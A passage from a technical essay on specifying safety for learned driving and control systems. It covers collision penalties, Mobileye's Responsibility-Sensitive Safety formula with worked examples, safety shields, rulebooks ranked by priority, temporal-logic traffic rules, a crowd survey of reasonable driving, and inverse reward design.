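The car in the first row avoids most collisions by hardly moving. Huang and colleagues conclude from the third row that code written by a language model can't reliably produce safe driving. But that code had half as many collisions per unit of distance as their own method. Both cars drove about the same distance per run, so the two measures are hard to reconcile, and the ranking is less certain than it appears from the 93%.

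None of these cars is close to safe by human standards. All five collided at least 0.8 times per kilometre, whereas Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that human drivers go about half a million miles between reported crashes. The gap is far too large for unreported scrapes to explain.

Huang and colleagues also removed the collision penalty and found that the car still had few collisions. They attribute this solely to the model's understanding of risk. But a collision also ended the run, so a car that crashed still lost the points it could have earned afterward.

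The vision-language models run only during training, so they can't slow the car down or misread a scene on the road, but their mistakes during training can still affect the finished policy. If the detector misses a cyclist, the second part of the reward doesn't account for it. Waymo's use of its Critic to train the Driver carries a similar risk. Huang and colleagues have tested their policy only in simulation, so they have no evidence of how well it would work on a real street.

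### What a successful transfer tests

When a controller works on hardware as it did in simulation, the simulator was accurate enough for the conditions the controller met, and the objective was good enough to produce the behaviour the designers measured. One can compensate for flaws in the other, as with the robot that fell over. Dragging its feet was a fast way to move only in the simulator. More accurate physics might have ruled out that gait without a change to the reward, but the researchers instead changed the reward to favour a better posture. A reward that transfers well may therefore contain corrections for one simulator, and engineers should check it again when they change the simulator.

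Transfer tests can't reveal a problem that neither the reward nor the measurements capture. In their original tests, Degrave and colleagues judged the plasma mainly by its current, position and shape. A controller could pass those tests while putting more heat on the vessel than a power plant could tolerate. The researchers suggest adding a target for the heat that reaches parts of the vessel.

The tests on TCV also last only one or two seconds each, and a few successful ones provide little evidence about rare failures. Degrave and colleagues trained their controllers to avoid the conditions that lead to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, but say this is no guarantee. For a tokamak that can't withstand certain disruptions, they recommend a separate protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller.

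## A safe following distance defined by formula

A protective layer like the one Degrave and colleagues recommend for tokamaks needs its own definition of safety. For cars, a widely known definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS treats safety as a condition that every action must meet rather than as part of the reward function.

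The designers of RSS had explained a year earlier why they didn't want to rely on a collision penalty. Early in training, a penalty large enough to make crashes very rare can teach a program not to drive at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) showed in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that it also makes the scores very noisy. They considered a program learning to overtake, which scores between −1 and 1 on every attempt without a crash. Suppose that one attempt in a million ends in a crash and scores −1,000,000. The variance of the scores is roughly *pr*², where *p* is the probability of a crash and *r* is the penalty. Here the variance is about a million, which makes learning very slow.

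They therefore split the driving system into two parts. A learned policy chooses a target speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. A planner that is not learned turns those choices into a cost function and finds the path that minimizes it while meeting fixed safety constraints. RSS defines such constraints precisely.

### Five rules and a gap

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy highway, with cars on every side, it can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim instead for a car that never causes a crash. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and interpret it as five rules:

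1. Don't hit another vehicle from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. Let the rear car travel at speed *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at *b*_max, the hardest braking assumed in the rules, and stops after a distance of *v*_f²/(2*b*_max).

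The rear car takes a response time *ρ* (rho) to react, and may be accelerating at up to *a* in the meantime. It covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *ρa*. It then brakes at *b*_min, the least braking that the rules require of it, and needs another (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*_min) to stop. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d*_min = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

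or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing stopping points is enough only if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. In that case, once the two speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. If the rear car's *b*_min were larger than the front car's *b*_max, the cars could touch while still moving, even with room between their calculated stopping points.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The table changes one parameter at a time.

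| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| Front car may brake at 9 m/s² | 46 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

Raising *b*_min from 4 to 6 cuts the gap by almost half. If each car is 5 metres long, it also raises the lane's capacity from about 1,500 to about 2,500 cars an hour. Whoever chooses the formula's parameters still decides how much risk to accept for faster traffic, even though the formula has no weight for collisions.

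### The proof and its assumptions

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this car never hits the one in front is by induction, showing that each safe moment leads to another. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, and there is no collision while the gap stays safe. If the gap shrinks to the minimum given by the formula, the car begins the proper response, and that minimum is large enough for the response to prevent a collision even in the worst case. The car then either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision and waits for a safe gap before moving. Either way, it continues only from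 a safe gap, so the same argument applies again.

RSS has a similar minimum for sideways distance, and a situation with two cars is dangerous only if both distances are too short. With many cars, the software calculates a response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits never conflict. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up whenever another approaches quickly from behind, because that could conflict with braking for the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

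Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, went further when it announced RSS by claiming that a car in a "Safe State" can't cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017). The claim is true only if "cause" means breaking the RSS rules, because a crash is still possible when another driver exceeds the assumed limits.

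The Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s². If a car like that braked fully in front of one following at 43 metres, the gap would be almost 3 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the front one at about 11 mph without having broken a rule.

The proof also assumes correct perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the first rule guarantees nothing if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. RSS would not have corrected the Uber software that kept changing its classification of a pedestrian or the Cruise software that misjudged where a woman was.

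Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. They aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving, and argue that they can validate their sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. Their calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, so that two systems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would fail together in about one hour out of a billion. Anything that tends to make both fail at once, such as heavy snow, would make joint failures more common.

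### Caution, blame and hidden children

One objection is that the gaps are too long. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenes for driving software, attributes this to the assumption that the rear car may keep accelerating throughout its response time and then brake only weakly. In the example, a rear car that held its speed for half a second and then braked as hard as the front car would need only 10 metres, not 43. Other drivers may also move into a 43-metre gap, forcing the car to drop back again.

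Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off, noting that normal traffic would be impossible if the rules had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads or for automated cars with faster responses and better brakes. This is a fair answer to the complaint about caution, but it leaves regulators with the hardest choice, which is what those values should be.

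A deeper objection is that a car can avoid blame and still hurt someone. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands on the pavement at a crossing, facing a red light, while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to assume the pedestrian will stay there, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. An objective that penalized expected injuries might have made the car slow down a little.

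The third and fifth rules address this objection. The third requires the car to brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, whatever colour the light is, and the fifth requires it to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* adds that the car should cross lane lines or use the shoulder if necessary. But these duties begin only once there is danger, so they don't affect how fast the car approaches. The fifth rule also ignores severity, so it doesn't require a car to scrape the vehicle beside it to avoid killing somebody ahead.

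Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must be able to stay 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian standing on a residential street. They assume the pedestrian might accelerate for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. An adult who notices the car may do that, but a small child may keep running.

Occlusion makes this worse, because the car can't respond to somebody it can't see. If it had to assume that a vehicle might come from behind every building at any speed, it could never join a main road. RSS therefore requires the car to plan for hidden road users, except those behaving unreasonably, such as a driver going far above the speed limit. The car may also assume that nobody will suddenly run out from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers make the same assumption on most streets, but many would slow down outside a school. RSS can reproduce that caution because its limits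 may vary by place, but somebody has to set a stricter limit near the school.

On a highway, a stopped car may be hidden behind the vehicle in front. At 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS allows the following car to drive as if the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that vehicle swerves away at the last moment, the following car may hit the stopped one without being responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may then be unclear who is to blame.

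### Who sets the parameters

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated cars (IEEE, 2022). Two companies could both consider how hard the car ahead might brake but assume different figures, and so keep different following distances.

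A companion guide, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025 to help developers apply the assumptions. IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. The working group planned a July workshop to consider new projects.

Mobileye counts RSS among its products, alongside the driving systems it sells to carmakers. That doesn't show how strictly a particular production car enforces the formula, or with what parameters. A buyer would need the parameter values to know what the proof guarantees.

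Researchers have also tried to adjust the parameters to driving conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) limits the rear car's assumed braking to what the reported road surface allows and increases the gap when visibility is poor. Suppose the rear car in the example can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road but only 4 m/s² on a wet one. If the software lowers only the rear car's figure, the gap grows from 24 to 43 metres. If it also assumes that the front car can't brake harder than 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 18 metres. Lowering only the rear car's figure is safer, because the front car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch. Adjusting the parameters also makes the gap depend on an estimate of the road surface, so a wrong estimate can make it too short.

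*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. Any connection delay adds to the response time, and in the original example an extra tenth of a second adds almost 4 metres to the required following distance. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the same formula to separate air taxis, but cautions that the formula doesn't guarantee good traffic flow.

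### Monitors built by computer

RSS can serve as a safety monitor for any planner, learned or not, but people had to derive its rules by hand. Shielding automates part of that work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how a computer can use a safety requirement and a simple model of the surroundings to work out which actions to block. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

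Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds one or two litres a second, and users draw up to one litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A program learns to save energy, and its reward does not need to include any of these limits.

The computer treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome that the model allows. If the valve opens at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank could fill completely before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. A monitor that checked only whether the tank was full would react too late. The shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation, so the program is otherwise free to learn. (The ACAS X cost table, by contrast, weighs bad outcomes by their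 probability.)

If the inflow sometimes reached three litres a second, which the model rules out, the tank could overflow despite the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the model from data and allows for the statistical error, so its guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence instead of certainty.

A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous movement. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is zero or more whenever the system is safe, such as the current gap minus the minimum gap. They allow only actions that keep *h* at the next step at or above (1 − *γ*)*h*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. With 10 metres to spare and *γ* = 0.2, the car may use up at most 2 metres in the first step and 1.6 in the next, so it can approach the limit but not cross it. In Shu, Xu and colleagues' (2025) *LA-RL*, a language model chooses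 when a simulated car changes lanes, and a planner with such a constraint controls the movement. The constraint has some slack so that the planner can find a path more often and drive less cautiously. In light traffic, every test run succeeded.

### Policies that rely on the monitor

A shield can either limit the learning program to safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe actions after it chooses. Suppose a car with the second kind of shield proposes to accelerate towards a stopped van, and the shield brakes instead. If the program gets the same reward as if it had chosen to brake, the reward doesn't teach it to brake. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

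*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise warns that a program may come to depend on its monitor and perform badly without it, though this doesn't matter as long as the monitor stays on. That is a lot to assume for a car. Uber, for example, switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because it conflicted with Uber's software. A monitor may also share sensors with the policy, in which case neither will respond to a pedestrian the sensors miss.

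Designers can instead subtract points each time the monitor blocks an action. Somebody must again choose the penalty, but a bad choice does less damage here because the monitor still blocks the action. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so this monitor has to stay on too.

When a monitor is added only after training, the policy is unaware of it and may keep attempting unsafe actions, according to earlier findings cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). That paper recommends using the same monitor in training and in service. Robot policies trained this way in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learned to avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy with its monitor in place, and leaves safety out of the task reward. These methods improve the policy and monitor as a pair, so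 their results do not show that the policy would be safe without the monitor.

Even a monitor that never fails can change how a car normally drives. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most shields of the second kind interrupt only when the program is about to do something unsafe. If the reward favours progress and gives nothing for extra distance, the best policy behind a slower car may be to follow at exactly the minimum gap. A minimum meant for emergencies then becomes the usual following distance, so any error in *b*_min or *b*_max affects the whole journey.

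## Ranked rules and temporal logic

Most traffic rules can't be absolute conditions like those of RSS, because a driver sometimes has to break one rule to keep another, for example by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room. Instead of weighting the rules, engineers can rank them, so that no gain on a lower rule makes up for breaking a higher one. They can also write each rule in temporal logic, so that a computer can check whether a drive obeyed it.

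### Passing a cyclist

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and grows with the seriousness of the breach. The engineers then rank the rules by priority, though they may leave some pairs unranked.

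The scores have to work even when the car can't avoid breaking a rule. If a speed-limit rule scored 1 for any speeding, a car already over the limit would get the same score whether or not it slowed down, so Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body. This gives the car an incentive to soften an impact, which Uber's emergency rules did not.

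Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The rules are to keep at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist, not to cross the line and to avoid delay.

| Path | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 4 s | 0 |

If the designers rank clearance first, delay second and the line third, squeezing past ranks below the other two paths because only it breaks the clearance rule. Of those two, staying behind causes more delay, so the car crosses the line. If the designers rank the line above delay, the car stays behind.

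A weighted sum can give a different answer. With a penalty of 10 points for each metre of missing clearance, 3 for each second across the line and a quarter of a point for each second of delay, the total is 15 for staying behind, 12 for crossing and 7 for squeezing past, so the car squeezes past. Doubling the clearance weight raises the penalty for squeezing past to 14, so the car crosses the line instead. But if the lane were slightly wider and the shortfall only 0.5 metres, the car would squeeze past again. With any finite weight, the car will accept a small enough shortfall to save time.

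Now suppose the designers still rank clearance first but don't rank the line and delay against each other. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks by more than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule by less. Staying behind is worse on delay, crossing is worse on the line, and the two do equally well on every higher-ranked rule. The rulebook therefore rules out squeezing past but leaves the other two paths unranked.

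Censi and colleagues see an incomplete ranking as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car must still choose an action when unranked rules conflict, so developers complete the ranking before the planning software uses it. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this step by requiring any two rules to be either ranked one above the other or given equal rank. Developers may still combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum.

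### Ranks, weights and waiting forever

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if a car can only keep or break each rule, with no degrees of violation. If four rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the penalty for breaking the top rule is 8, which exceeds the total of 7 for breaking all the others. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving software, uses powers of two this way to grade failures.

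This stops working once violations come in degrees, as with the cyclist's clearance. Mathematicians call a strict ranking lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words by first letter, then second. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single reward function of the standard kind can express such an objective, except in degenerate cases. The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses several reward functions. It looks for the policies that maximize the first, then for those among them that maximize the second, and so on.

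The first step may leave very few policies to choose from. In the delivery van example, passing has a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision and waiting has none. If avoiding collisions ranks first, waiting is the only policy left, and the length of the delay has no effect on the choice. The car would wait all day behind a van that has broken down. If the van would stay for *N* steps, a car using a weighted sum passes it whenever the collision penalty is below 1,000 × (*N* − 1), so with any finite penalty the car will pass if the delay is long enough.

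Almost every movement on a real street carries some risk, so tiny differences in estimated risk could determine every choice the vehicle makes. The original rulebook method compares definite outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to uncertain ones, but a designer still has to decide when a difference in risk is large enough to matter.

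### Capping expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process avoids the endless wait by allowing a limited amount of harm. As with Li and Okhrin's "ethical" car, the program maximizes expected reward while keeping expected harm, which is measured separately, within a cap. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this one of the most popular ways to set up safe learning.

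Suppose the designers allow one collision for every 2,000 vans. Passing every van would cause two collisions, so the best policy passes half of them, for instance by tossing a coin each time. The car then spends an average of 5.5 steps on the street instead of 10.

According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual way to solve such problems is with an adjustable multiplier *λ* on the cost, like the one Li and Okhrin used. For the van, *λ* settles at 9,000, the collision penalty at which passing and waiting score the same. This method still uses a weight, but the algorithm calculates it from the cap, which is an improvement because people can more easily discuss whether one collision in 2,000 is acceptable than whether a collision is worth 9,000 points.

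Designers still have to choose some weights. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) gives collisions and lane departures as examples of what its cost function measures. A single cap covers both, so the designers must decide how many departures are as bad as one collision. The cap also applies to the average over many trips, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trip will stay within it, and the program gains nothing by reducing harm below it.

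The coin toss illustrates another difference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that under a ranking, one policy can be the best from every starting point. A constrained problem may have no such policy, because how much risk the car may take in one place depends on how much of its risk budget it uses elsewhere.

### Training with ranked objectives

In another paper called *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross intersections without traffic lights. They ranked five objectives: safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), low risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. They warn that under a strict ranking a car may never move, because a negligible gain in clearance outranks any amount of progress.

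For each action and objective, a neural network predicts a range of possible future rewards, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. The program measures how far each action falls short of the best available value across that range. If two actions differ by no more than a set tolerance, they count as tied, and the next objective decides. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, actions that fall short on safety by 0.05 and 0.15 are tied, so the next objective, risk, decides between them.

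The table compares this method with a standard weighted sum of the same objectives. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and other road users as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Successful runs, weighted sum | Successful runs, ranking | Runs with a collision, weighted sum | Runs with a collision, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
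| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The ranking helped most in heavy traffic, but the car still crashed in a third of its crossings, far too often for use on a street. The results also don't show that ranking beats every weighted sum, since the researchers compared it with only one set of weights, taken from earlier work. The tolerance also needed tuning. When they doubled it to 0.4, the success rate in the heaviest traffic fell to 45.5%, barely better than the weighted sum's.

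Weights may still suit matters of taste. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let a user change the weights on speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness without retraining the simulated car. The penalties for collisions and leaving the road are in a separate part of the reward that the user can't change.

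### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

The rules in a ranking still have to be exact. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds them from plain statements, such as "the car is stopped", and operators that specify when those statements are true. G*a* means that *a* is always true, F*a* that it is eventually true, and *a* U *b* that *a* stays true until *b* becomes true. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the example of a pendulum that a program must swing up and balance. The whole task can be written as FG*up*, which means that the pendulum eventually reaches the upright position and stays there forever.

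Signal temporal logic adds measurements and time limits. For example, F₍₀,₃₎(*speed* < 0.1) means that the speed drops below 0.1 metres per second within three seconds. A rule for stopped school buses could be

G( *meets* → (*d* > 0 U *off*) ).

Here *meets* is true while the car is behind a bus whose signals are on, *d* is the distance in metres from the car's front bumper to the point where it must stop, and *off* means that the signals are off. In words, whenever a car is behind a bus whose signals are on, the car must stay short of the stopping point until the signals go off.

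A robustness score measures how far a drive is from breaking the formula, or how far it is from obeying it. The condition *d* > 0 has a score of *d*, while a yes-or-no fact scores plus infinity if true and minus infinity if false. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. For "until", the computer finds the lowest *d* before each moment when the signals are off, then keeps the highest of these values. When *meets* is false, the rule doesn't apply and scores plus infinity.

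| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus signals | on | on | on | on | off | off |
| *d* for car A | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| *d* for car B | 12 | 6 | 3 | −4 | −10 | −16 |

Car A stays at least 2 metres short of the stopping point until the signals go off, so it scores 2. Car B is 4 metres past the stopping point while the signals are still on, so it scores −4. Engineers can train a policy to raise the score, or search a simulator for the situations that make it lowest. A score of 0.1 would show them a near miss that they couldn't see from a pass or fail result.

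The formula has at least two faults. First, the score measures distance and not danger, so a car that creeps 4 metres too far and stops gets the same −4 as car B, which keeps going. Second, "until" requires the signals to go off at some point, so a car that has waited correctly scores minus infinity if the recording ends while children are still boarding. Engineers can fix the second fault with a weaker form of "until".

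The third fault is more serious. In the Atlanta incident, the Waymo car came out of a side street beside the bus. It was never behind the bus, so *meets* was never true and the formula counts the drive as legal. Even an error-free check of a formula can ​pass behavior that the formula was meant to forbid.

A rule's score may also need adjusting so that it keeps rising as a violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues wrote 19 driving rules, most of them in signal temporal logic. Their score for leaving the road adds a term for distance from the road to the area of the car that is off it, because the area stops growing once the whole car is off.

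### Traffic law as a program

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has spent years translating traffic law into formal logic. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Albert Rizaldi and Althoff formalised parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Rizaldi and colleagues then expressed three German overtaking rules in linear temporal logic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes how they verified the rules with a theorem prover and used them to monitor a vehicle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists later papers on interstates and intersections.

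With rules in this form, a computer can identify from a recorded drive which rule the car broke and when. The theorem prover checks that the reasoning follows from the formal definitions, but lawyers still have to judge whether the definitions match the law. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes combining rules in one model and searching it by computer for conflicts between them. If Waymo's aims of waiting for school buses and not blocking priority vehicles had both been in such a model, a search might have found the conflict before it arose on the road.

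Writing enough rules to cover the traffic code is a practical obstacle. As of 2020, no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules existed. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

Engineers can train a car on a rule of this kind by turning the rule into a reward machine, a small diagram of states that tracks what has happened so far. An ordinary reward function scores each step from the present state and action, which isn't enough for a stop sign, because whether a car may cross the line at 5 mph depends on whether it stopped a moment ago. A reward machine for the sign starts in the state "not yet stopped" and moves to "stopped" when the car halts near the line. The car loses 10 points only if it crosses while the machine is still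 in "not yet stopped".

A computer can trace every route through such a machine and check, for example, that every route that crosses the line includes a stop or a penalty. The machine still outputs points, so the designers have to choose the value of 10 and weigh it against everything else in the reward.

### What finite experience can guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that a learning program can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for a temporal-logic objective in every environment, after a finite amount of practice, only if a fixed number of steps settles whether the formula is true. "Always" and "eventually" without a time limit do not meet this condition.

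Their reasoning uses two almost identical worlds. In both, the program starts in one state and has two buttons. One button leads to the goal with probability *p* and the other leads to a dead end with probability *p*. Otherwise, nothing happens. The two worlds differ only in which button is which. Until the program has seen one of these events, it can only guess, and a wrong guess means that it will never reach the goal. To be right with probability 1 − *δ*, it needs at least

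*N* = ln(2*δ*) / ln(1 − *p*)

tries. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 if *p* is one in 1,000 and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. The program doesn't know *p*, so it can't choose an *N* in advance that is sure to be enough. This is much the same arithmetic that produced RAND's 275 million miles.

The theorem is less damaging for cars than it sounds, because driving trips end. Designers can replace "never pass a stopped school bus" with "do not pass a stopped school bus in the next two hours", and a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the car obeyed. The guarantee also becomes possible if engineers know a lower bound on *p*. Ordinary discounted rewards avoid the problem only by giving the distant future almost no weight. But even when a guarantee exists, it may require more data than anyone can collect.

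Many existing methods convert the formula into rewards with adjustable settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that these rewards match the formula only in the limit of those settings, which no actual value reaches, and calls them proxies for it. In 2019, other researchers discovered that one early conversion, from 2014, was wrong in some cases. So even a designer who writes a perfect formula may train the car on a different objective.

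### Asking drivers what is reasonable

Much of traffic law depends on words such as "reasonable", which have no obvious formula. People who labelled driving scenes for *DriveJudge* (2026) judged it reasonable for a car to edge across a double yellow line around a stopped truck, but unreasonable for a car to stay in the opposite lane "too long", which a formula would have to define as a number of seconds.

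Surveys are one way to find such numbers and test the order of the rules. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed pairs of simulated drives to 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience and asked which drive was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Without seeing the data, experts had written a rulebook with 14 rules. The rulebook agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, while the typical participant agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1% of the time.

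A weighted sum fitted to the answers did about as well, at 79.1%. The two methods differed more in their errors than in their accuracy. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The weighted sum ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although 29 of 34 people chose hitting the vehicle. The rulebook could not produce that error, because its top rule was to avoid pedestrians and cyclists.

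In another pair, the car either strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook selected the close pass because it ranked keeping to the correct side above keeping a safe distance. All 14 people who saw the pair disagreed.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from such data. This makes the ranking less strict, as Abouelazm and colleagues' tolerance does. If the car could ignore 10 centimetres of missing clearance, it would pass a cyclist at 1.4 metres to save one second.

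Chang and colleagues tried changing the order instead. Their standard rulebook matched 80.9% of the crowd's preferences in the same data. In one scene, pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving away from them above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Giving each scene its own order raised agreement to about 85%, but the researchers chose each order using the same preferences they scored it on, so the true gain is probably smaller. A car would also have to recognise which kind of scene it was in to use the right order.

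The rulebook's verdicts depended on definitions as well as priorities. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as on the correct side if its centre was there, rather than requiring its whole body to be there, 69 verdicts changed.

The survey scenes had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, so the survey can't settle how to pass a cyclist, let alone which crash is worse. Censi and colleagues ran a simulation in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and took the harder impact. Censi and colleagues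 argue that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after a public debate.

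## Inferring what the designer meant

A formal rule covers only the situations its writers had in mind. The school bus formula, for example, did not apply to a car coming out of a side street. A reward function has the same limit, but an optimiser applies it in every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she was thinking about. It may reveal nothing about what she wanted in others.

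In one example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later comes to lava, which she never considered.

### Grass, dirt and lava

Suppose the engineer's true reward is *w* and she writes *w′*. The model assumes that

*P*(*w′* | *w*) = exp(*β* · *V*(*w′*, *w*)) / *Z*(*w*).

Here *V*(*w′*, *w*) is the true value of the behaviour that *w′* produces in the training environment. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities total 1. The number *β* (beta) describes her skill. When *β* is zero she picks a reward at random, and when it is high she nearly always picks one that produces the behaviour she wants. Multiplying *P*(*w′* | *w*) by the initial probability of *w* and rescaling gives the probability that she meant *w*.

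Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. The engineer writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that the true reward for dirt is −1, and that the true reward for grass is equally likely to be −3 or −1. Finally, suppose *β* is 0.5, and half of the reward functions she could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route.

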